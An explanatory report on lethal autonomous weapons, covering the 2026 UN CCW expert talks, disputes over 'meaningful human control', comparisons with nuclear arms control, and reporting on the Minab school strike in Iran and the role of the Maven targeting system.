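# Autonomous weapons, human control and the lessons of nuclear arms control

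## What autonomous weapons are and how arms control works

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons at the United Nations since 2013. The talks take place under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will bind them.

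The disagreement is partly about what autonomous weapons resemble. Some governments regard them as ordinary arms, already covered by the law of war. Some campaigners and scholars consider them closer to weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and anything comparably destructive) and look to nuclear arms control for a model. Both views depend on which weapons count as autonomous, and states agreed on wording for that in September 2026.

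### The wording of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts, a CCW body open to every party, adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a "lethal autonomous weapon system". The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the paragraph a working characterization, and states can still change it.

A weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so a radar on one vehicle, targeting software on another and a missile on a third may make up a single system.

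The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Engaging a target means attacking it. In practice, the machine identifies and selects targets by comparing sensor readings with a stored description. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, uses the term "target profile" for the conditions under which a system applies force. The profile might be a radar frequency, or the shape and heat of a tank. The system treats anything that fits the profile as a target, including things its designers never had in mind.

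The system must be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life", and do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". People still build the weapon, decide where to send it and switch it on, but once it is on, no human decides which particular person or object it hits.

Before the group adopted the report, the Chair stated for the record how the group had understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and what a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. Under a literal reading, a gun with an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even while its crew aims it by hand.

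One large exception is that a system falls outside the characterization when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The Chair's example was a particular formation that those people have identified. The exception does not apply if they have only named a category and the system works out which objects in it to attack. Three days earlier, Norway had raised some harder cases in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway read the draft as excluding a weapon sent after a vehicle with a known licence plate or a convoy of tanks on a given road, but it thought a weapon sent after three chosen combatants in different parts of the battlefield would count as autonomous. The last case is debatable because a person has picked all three targets, and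 the Chair's statement does not settle it.

This definition covers some weapons that are decades old. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships. In automatic mode it detects incoming missiles, computes which ones threaten the ship and fires on its own, because the crew would have only seconds to react. It mostly shoots at objects with nobody aboard, but it can also hit crewed aircraft, and that capability is enough to meet the definition. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a comparable mode. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for radar signals and dives into the transmitter. The operator chooses a category of target, enemy radars in that area, but does not know which radar Harpy will hit.

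Other old munitions probably don't count as autonomous weapons, because they select targets only within a group that people have chosen. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes guided weapons in which a carrier releases submunitions over a chosen cluster of targets, and each submunition then picks its own target within the cluster.

Newer weapons can leave fewer decisions to the user. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the area the user selects.

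### What the wording leaves open

The reference to loss of life was contentious to the end. Denmark pointed out in the United Nations debate of 1 September that the law on weapons contains no test of lethality. Belgium feared that such a test would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" arms, while Greece thought lethality crucial. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept a system within the characterization even if its user only meant to damage objects or cause injury, and the Chair's emphasis on capability supports the same reading. A lethal weapon put to a non-lethal use is therefore covered, but a system that cannot kill would still seem to fall outside the characterization. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, as reproduced by CNAS (2023), applies to both lethal and non-lethal force but excludes cyber capabilities.

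The formula is harder to apply to networks. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, calls it a mixed success in a post for EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the system to parts that the weapon needs to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station is not part of the weapon. The Chair maintained that "operating together" means much the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the parts of the weapon system in advance.

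Sari adds that the word "capable", read literally, could cover single components merely because they might contribute to an attack. This seems too strong. The adopted sentence requires the combination to have the capability, so a radar on its own does not count as an autonomous weapon. But Sari is right that the sentence gives no way to tell where the combination ends, and legal duties depend on that.

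### People in, on and out of the loop

Some autonomy is common in modern weapons. Conn (2025) lists navigation, obstacle avoidance and assisted decision-making among the functions a machine can perform alone. None of these makes a weapon autonomous in the sense used at the UN. A remotely piloted drone may hold its course for hours without help, but a crew watches the video, chooses the target and fires. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, but a person decides whether to attack.

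Military writers describe the differences by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle that runs from finding a target to attacking it. A person in the loop must act before each attack can go ahead. A person on the loop watches and can stop an attack, but the weapon proceeds if the person does nothing. When the person is out of the loop, the weapon completes the cycle alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) divide the same range into five levels, which correspond to these positions as follows.

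| Level | Division of work | Person's place | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person finds the target, chooses it and starts the attack | In the loop | Remotely piloted drone |
| 2 | Software offers several targets and a person picks | In the loop | Decision-support system |
| 3 | Software picks the target and a person approves or refuses | In the loop | Decision-support system |
| 4 | The weapon picks and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | On the loop | Phalanx in automatic mode |
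| 5 | The weapon picks and attacks according to goals set beforehand | Out of the loop | Harpy after launch |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default and permit less control only under specific exceptions. They exclude level 3 from the default, even though a person still approves every attack at that level. Approving a machine's choice is easier than making one's own, and someone with a long list of targets and little time may approve nearly all of them. At level 4, a supervisor can abort an attack but has little chance to do so if it is over in two seconds. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude control that is only nominal.

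The US definition of autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, expressly includes supervised systems that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further human input. The UN wording has no such clause, but the Chair's reading leads to the same result, because a weapon with an abort button can still attack when nobody presses it.

### The law that already applies

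States broadly agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous weapons. Even Russia, which sees no convincing case for new restrictions, said so at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check that the target is what it appears to be, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change.

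A commander firing an ordinary missile can weigh these things for one target at one time. Before launching Harpy, the commander has to weigh them for every radar the drone might find, and the assessment has to hold for as long as the drone is in the air. A radar in an empty field in the morning may have a line of refugees beside it by noon. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS placed the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and expressly not on machines. Some military lawyers are more permissive, reading the rules on precautions as prescribing an analysis that software might one day carry out as well as a person.

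A related rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that experts disagree about whether a whole class of targets can count as a "specific military objective". If it can, existing law permits much of what campaigners want to stop; otherwise, many uses of a weapon like Harpy are already unlawful and no new treaty is needed to prohibit them.

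States are also supposed to examine weapons before they use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The disarmament group Article 36 is named after this provision. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result. The duty binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States and Türkiye are not parties. Türkiye reminded the experts of this on 4 September and insisted that each state conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

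The vagueness about networks would have practical effects on legal reviews of weapons. If a sensor counts as part of an autonomous weapon system because it may feed data into an attack, a state may have to review the sensor too, and Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended that. Software updates also complicate reviews because they can change how a weapon chooses its targets after lawyers have approved it. The 2025 draft therefore called for a new review of any modification that significantly affects target selection.

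### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and deals with conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. The convention itself contains general provisions, and five protocols set the limits on specific weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. New rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

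Experts discussed the subject at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest mandate, from 2024 to 2026, was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty. On 3 September 2026, according to that day's United Nations transcript, France reminded colleagues that they had no mandate to negotiate one.

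All of these bodies decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no party objects. A single government can therefore block a text that more than a hundred others support. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) says this gives either country a veto over any move towards binding rules.

More often, the rule quietly leads to disputed text being deleted. The December 2025 draft contained a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. The Chair thought that "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Because no acceptable verb was available, the Chair removed the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but continued to work with the draft.

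In den Bosch defended the process when presenting the report to the United Nations preparatory meeting, arguing that the CCW brings together states with very different security outlooks and military technology. The argument has some merit, since rules that the main producers of autonomous weapons reject would not cover most of the weapons. But those producers know that nothing can happen without them, and they can use that as leverage in negotiations.

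### Four kinds of arms control

An agreement on autonomous weapons could take several forms. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* sorts past agreements by the stage they restrict, from the technology behind a weapon to its use in battle. The table gives a nuclear and a non-nuclear example of each kind.

| Kind | What states undertake | Nuclear example | Non-nuclear example |
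|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping spread | To keep a weapon, or the means to make it, from new owners | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) |
| Limiting numbers | To stay under a ceiling | New START (2010) | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) |
| Banning possession | To give the weapon up | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) |
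| Restricting use | To refrain from certain uses | Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) | Submarine warfare rules (1930 and 1936) |

Non-proliferation agreements, which aim to stop weapons from spreading, act earliest, by restricting access to materials and know-how. They don't have to be treaties. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among exporting states. Ceilings let every party keep the weapon but limit the amount. New START capped the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each, and the Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships.

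A ban on possessing a weapon does not prohibit the technology used to make it. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty may still make explosives and fuses, but they may not assemble them into anti-personnel mines. Such a ban also binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

Restrictions on use let states keep their arsenals. In a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against the Latin American and Caribbean states in the treaty's nuclear-free zone. Such promises can fail, as the rules on submarine warfare did. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was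 vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

The experts' text of September 2026 is mostly about the use of autonomous weapons, meaning how people should control them, test them and be held accountable for them. The deleted paragraph on making and stockpiling would have brought the text closer to a ban on possession, at least for weapons that cannot comply with the law.

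## How "meaningful human control" became a negotiating term

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about British policy. The UK government had told Parliament that people would always control its weapons. In April 2013 the disarmament group Article 36 published a response, *Killer Robots*, objecting that the government had not explained what kind of control it meant. The group called for "meaningful human control" over "individual attacks".

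Article 36 later explained the reasoning. Hardly anyone would accept a machine that applies force with no human control at all. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. "Meaningful" refers to what is missing in the second case. The group preferred it to "effective" or "sufficient", partly because those words suggest a technical test.

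The other half of the demand, "individual attacks", received less attention, and the UN drafts did not keep the phrase. It matters because if each attack needs its own human decision, a commander cannot authorise a day of killing across a province with a single order.

Several governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" when experts first met in Geneva in 2014. The United States did not, since it already had its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which preserved human responsibility for decisions to use weapons but left out the phrase.

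### The drafts of 2024 to 2026

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the Chair revised after each round of talks. According to Digital Watch's summary, the November 2024 version would have banned the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This was a strong rule, because using a weapon without the required control would be illegal for that reason alone. But "context-appropriate" was weaker than "meaningful". Although it sensibly allows supervision of a ship's missile-defence gun to differ from supervision of a drone over a town, it also lets a government argue that a given context requires very little control.

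In 2025, delegations argued over what "meaningful human control" meant. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the Chair on the term, a paper on the "human element" from eleven European states, and draft articles "on the basis of international humanitarian law" from eleven other states, including the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) also records technical debates about the term at the September session.

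The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS replaced the separate prohibition with a statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It also listed measures through which states "should" ensure such control, which added some detail about what control involves.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the Chair also moved the wording from the part of the draft about existing humanitarian law to the obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suited governments that deny that existing law requires human control. It could also have helped the other side, because a specific obligation adds something to the law, but the word "should" made this one a recommendation.

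In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). Many delegations objected. Good faith and care are qualities of the person who decides. They don't guarantee control over the weapon, since a commander can act honestly and carefully and still launch something that nobody can stop.

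The wording also matters outside Geneva. Under the reported terms of OpenAI's contract with the US military, which Varella quotes, the company's AI may not run autonomous weapons by itself if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This term restricts nothing unless a law, regulation or policy requires human control.

The text changed most in the last week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report of 7 July 2026 and a revision of 3 September, the day before the group adopted it. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the June draft with the adopted report in 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Besides the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling, the experts had removed:

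- the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work
- the ban on using an autonomous weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects
- the rule that the system may not substantially change its targets or mission without a human's action or approval
- the limit on how many attacks it may carry out by itself
- the review of later modifications

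The wording of the central requirement also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the June draft to "control and human judgement" in the adopted report. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to put "human" before both nouns. According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan wanted the same because, in the new order, "control" could mean control by a machine alone.

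That reading is possible but strained. The report still requires human judgement and includes a section on responsibility and accountability. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that "human control over the functioning of these weapon systems" helps to ensure compliance with the law, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia added that each state should choose its own forms of control. But campaigners lost a sentence, agreed by everyone, saying that a person must control the weapon.

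Supporters of the older phrase have not given it up. A side event in Geneva that September had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. In its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross still called on states to preserve "meaningful human control".

### What control is said to require

In 2025, Pakistan offered a useful distinction between judgement and control, as 한겨레21 describes. Judgement means deciding whether an attack satisfies the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting the attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. A commander who correctly judges that an attack has become unlawful but cannot call it off has judgement without control.

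Both depend on understanding the weapon. A system trained to recognise riflemen may have learned to recognise people holding something long and thin, so it might attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. The user needs to know about such weaknesses before launch. At the September session, a representative of the University of Nottingham proposed calling a system predictable if people can reliably expect its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use, and explainable if it lets them understand its outputs and behaviour. Traceability would mean recording and preserving what the system took in and did, so that investigators can reconstruct it.

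Türkiye answered that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for a system that learns. Pakistan agreed but said nobody was asking for it. Italy considered traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended attacks, and Mexico welcomed both, along with predictability, at the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Israel had a more basic objection to the separate ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. In its view, humanitarian law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but lawful use does not depend on the attacker foreseeing the weapon's own effects.

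This is partly right, since any weapon can behave unexpectedly. But an attacker who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot reasonably estimate the harm it will cause. The adopted report keeps part of the idea. When presenting it, the Chair described a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

Limits on a weapon's operation are needed because understanding the machine is of little use if the situation changes after launch. The December 2025 draft listed limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. All four reduce what the commander must foresee. If a weapon is restricted to tanks, for example, its software never has to determine whether someone is a combatant. The draft also recommended a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects. It contained no figures, so even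 an area of a thousand square kilometres would count as a geographical limit.

Limits also lose their value if the weapon can alter them. The December draft therefore said that the system should not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. According to Acheson, some participants worried about the word "significantly." By September, the draft final report was stricter and allowed only a human to change the target and mission parameters. The experts then deleted this provision, along with others.

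The ability to intervene is a more disputed component. Campaigners usually want someone to be able to stop an attack. The December draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism, so a timer would be enough. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre did not make intervention a separate condition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the think tank CNAS. Their conditions were informed and conscious decisions, enough information about the target, weapon and context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and tested weapons with trained operators. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell after firing it, but few people would say that they lack control over their guns.

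The comparison with artillery has limits, because a shell lands within a minute or so, while a loitering munition can stay in the air for hours. The longer a weapon acts alone, the stronger the case for letting a person abort the attack. But an abort button is useful only if someone has the time and information to use it, and rushed approvals in recent wars give reason to doubt that they would. People can also cause accidents by intervening, an objection that has also been raised about nuclear command.

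Finally, control is supposed to leave a person who can answer for the result. The December draft placed autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". It directed states to investigate incidents and recommended interfaces that people can understand. The responsible person need not be the operator. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, counts legal advisers as part of human control because they assess whether a weapon can comply with the law before anyone launches it. This is plausible, but it spreads responsibility over more people, and an operator might blame the lawyer who approved the system. Records would help settle such cases. Moon Ah-young, who leads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and observed the talks, told 한겨레21 that the deletion of traceability had weakened the basis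 for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what these components have in common. The best-known attempt is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018). They adapt theories of free will and moral responsibility, which are about when a person's action is truly under that person's control, to systems made of people and machines. They propose two conditions.

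The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to attack a group because its members are enemy fighters. If they surrender, the reason to attack disappears, and a system that tracks the commander's reasons would stop. A system that responds only to body heat and movement would continue, because surrendering changes neither.

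The second condition, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justly hold him or her responsible for those effects. An officer who signs off on a weapon without understanding how it selects targets does not meet this condition, even though a court could identify the officer.

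On this account, control does not depend on how close the operator is to the trigger. A person who approves every strike on a computer's advice, with no idea where the advice comes from, may have less control than a team that designed a weapon well and sent it on a narrow mission. This explains why keeping a person in the loop is not sufficient, and suggests it is not always necessary.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has gaps as a rule for soldiers. They do not specify how responsive a weapon must be to human reasons, and the people whose reasons count may disagree. A commander, for example, may want speed when the designers put caution first. No present weapon can respond to every consideration that bears on an attack, but the limits in the UN drafts can partly make up for this. If a weapon flies for only ten minutes over a place the commander has just examined, the reasons for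 the attack will probably still hold when it strikes, even though the weapon cannot recognise them.

### One munition, two missions

A hypothetical commander has a loitering munition that can attack anything that fits a stored target profile. On the first mission, it searches for enemy radars over 5 square kilometres for 10 minutes. On the second, it searches for people who look like enemy fighters over 500 square kilometres for a day.

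The second area is 100 times as large and the second flight 144 times as long, so the commander has 14,400 times as much area multiplied by time to assess in advance. That figure gives a rough sense of how much more could change, but it isn't a legal measure. The targets also differ. An enemy radar gives off a signal that software can match, and it stays a military object until someone switches it off or captures it. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing, and the law forbids attacks on anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

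The table applies the main formulas, assuming that the first mission meets the ordinary law of war. The last row gives the ICRC's (2026) proposal for a binding treaty, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A bridge or a house that becomes a military objective because of how an army uses it would not qualify.

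| Formula | Radars, 5 km², 10 minutes | People, 500 km², one day |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013: "meaningful human control" over "individual attacks" | Probably permitted, if the commander knows the area | Ruled out, because nobody can assess the particular attack |
| Draft of November 2024: no use without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Permitted | Ruled out, unless the context is taken to require very little control |
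| Draft of December 2025: control "is needed" and states "should" limit the mission | Permitted, with an abort or a timer | Contrary to the recommended restriction to military objects, and banned if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects |
| US proposal of March 2026: "good faith human judgement and care" | Permitted | Permitted if the commander honestly and carefully judges it lawful |
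| Adopted report of September 2026: "control and human judgement" | Permitted | No specific ban, so the answer depends on general law and on what counts as control |
| ICRC proposal of August 2026 | Permitted for military radars | Prohibited |

Every formula allows the first mission, so none of them bans autonomous weapons outright. They differ on the second. Under the US wording, the answer depends on the commander's state of mind. Under the adopted wording, a government could argue that a boundary programmed into the munition and a 24-hour timer are "control", and that the commander supplied the "human judgement" before launch. Critics would reply that a commander judging in the morning could know little about a stranger the munition encounters at night. The adopted wording leaves this dispute open, but the ICRC rule settles it because it depends on the type of target, not the quality of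 the control.

The deleted limit on the number of attacks would matter if the commander launched two hundred munitions, but not if the commander launched only one, because each munition destroys itself when it strikes and so can attack only once.

The most difficult mission falls between these two. The weapon again targets radars, but it operates over an area of 500 square kilometres for a day. The ICRC proposal does not exclude the mission by target type. Under the other formulas, someone must decide how large the area and how long the flight can be before the commander no longer has control. States have not agreed on a figure for either.

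### Whether the phrase is too vague

The oldest complaint about "meaningful human control" is that nobody can apply it. Because "meaningful" is undefined, an engineer cannot test a weapon against the standard, and a soldier cannot tell whether a 500-square-kilometre search is allowed. Some delegations add that the concept does not appear in humanitarian law. Trabucco, a Hoover Institution author, puts the lack of agreed definitions first among the obstacles to regulating military AI.

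Vagueness can also hide disagreement. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it wanted legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches", while Russia wants national approaches, yet both could join a consensus on "control and human judgement". Aurel Sari, discussing the characterization of autonomous weapons for EJIL: Talk!, expects the questions that the experts left unresolved to return in future negotiations. Unresolved questions about control will probably return too.

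Defenders reply that the law often uses open standards. Courts ask whether a driver took "reasonable" care, though no statute lists every reasonable way to drive. Humanitarian law forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without quantifying either. Israel relied on such a standard when it said that attackers must make a reasonable effort to assess harm. On the phrase's novelty, Pakistan argued in March that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets this century's challenges, not by whether its words already appear in the law.

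The reply has merit, but "reasonable" has a meaning because judges have applied it to thousands of cases, and few decisions about military targets ever reach a court. Courts do little to clarify "excessive" for the same reason, yet armies manage to use it by training officers and writing manuals. They could do the same for human control, but the armed forces that write the manuals would then largely decide what it means. That is a reason to put specific measures into an agreement alongside the general phrase.

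Defenders also credit the vagueness with bringing states together. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly argued that the imprecision helped the phrase win support from governments that disagreed about much else. She also warned that a loose reading could weaken existing protections, and proposed treating humanitarian law as the minimum that any interpretation must meet.

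Support for the drafts grew from 42 states, which called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But these states were backing a text that contained measures, so the general phrase cannot fully explain the growth. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes even the adopted report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though the report does not fully reflect the progress made.

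The last week of talks raises some doubt about how much of an obstacle vagueness really was. On 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day the University of Nottingham's representative defined the terms and noted that they were already common in AI and robotics, but the experts still deleted them. The United States opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects on other grounds, arguing that it duplicated the general duty to obey the law. Austria replied that the provision had been in the draft for a long time and no delegation had questioned it.

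## The Minab school strike and other tests of human control in war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. The attack now comes up constantly in arguments about AI and human control, even though people approved the target and the missile was of a type that entered service in the 1980s.

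### The strike and the dead

Just Security places the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Other accounts mention only two missiles.

The missiles were almost certainly American. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reported evidence that a Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the area, and the United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks. Iran also published photographs of missile fragments. These would be weak evidence alone, since Iran controlled the site, but Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* describes how The New York Times matched them to Tomahawk parts photographed earlier in Yemen.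 *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The death toll is less exact. Iranian state media claimed 175 dead, and many Western outlets repeated the figure. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, although most reports call the school a girls' school. Shalev cites a separate count by independent investigators, who found 157 dead, 123 of them children. The two later counts nearly agree, so the true number is probably close to them.

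### How a school stayed on a target list

The building once stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. It was walled off from the compound between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited by Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media. But The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites people briefed on the inquiry as saying that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop American targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there reportedly turned the data into coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

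One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. American doctrine also includes an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, called "target vetting", but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out for Minab.

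In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This explanation for the attack differs from the one based on an old label in a database. Both could be true if someone reported that the commander was in the compound and the building was selected from the database, but no published account connects them.

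The mission concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime, because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's work credible. Rona (2026), a lawyer more sympathetic to the mission, thought it could have said more to make a convincing case, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had made the narrower charge that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That charge is easier to support because it doesn't depend on what anyone at Central Command knew about the risk.

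The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Cooper said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, after the elections (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Public knowledge of the target data therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials. However, several news organisations have heard similar accounts from them, and satellite images independently show that the school had been separate for years. The claim that the data was stale is about as well supported as it can be without an official finding.

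### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by the American company Palantir, is a decision-support system that combines data from many sources and helps staff assemble lists of targets. US and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people work at once and some targets had been on file for years.

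Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had. Accounts of the software's general role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The military had listed the school building for years, so finding it did not require AI.

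The more specific allegation, from a Bloomberg investigation retold in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), is that people relied on Maven to catch mistakes. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command personnel expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The headline overstates AI's role, because the investigators also blamed outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the attack.

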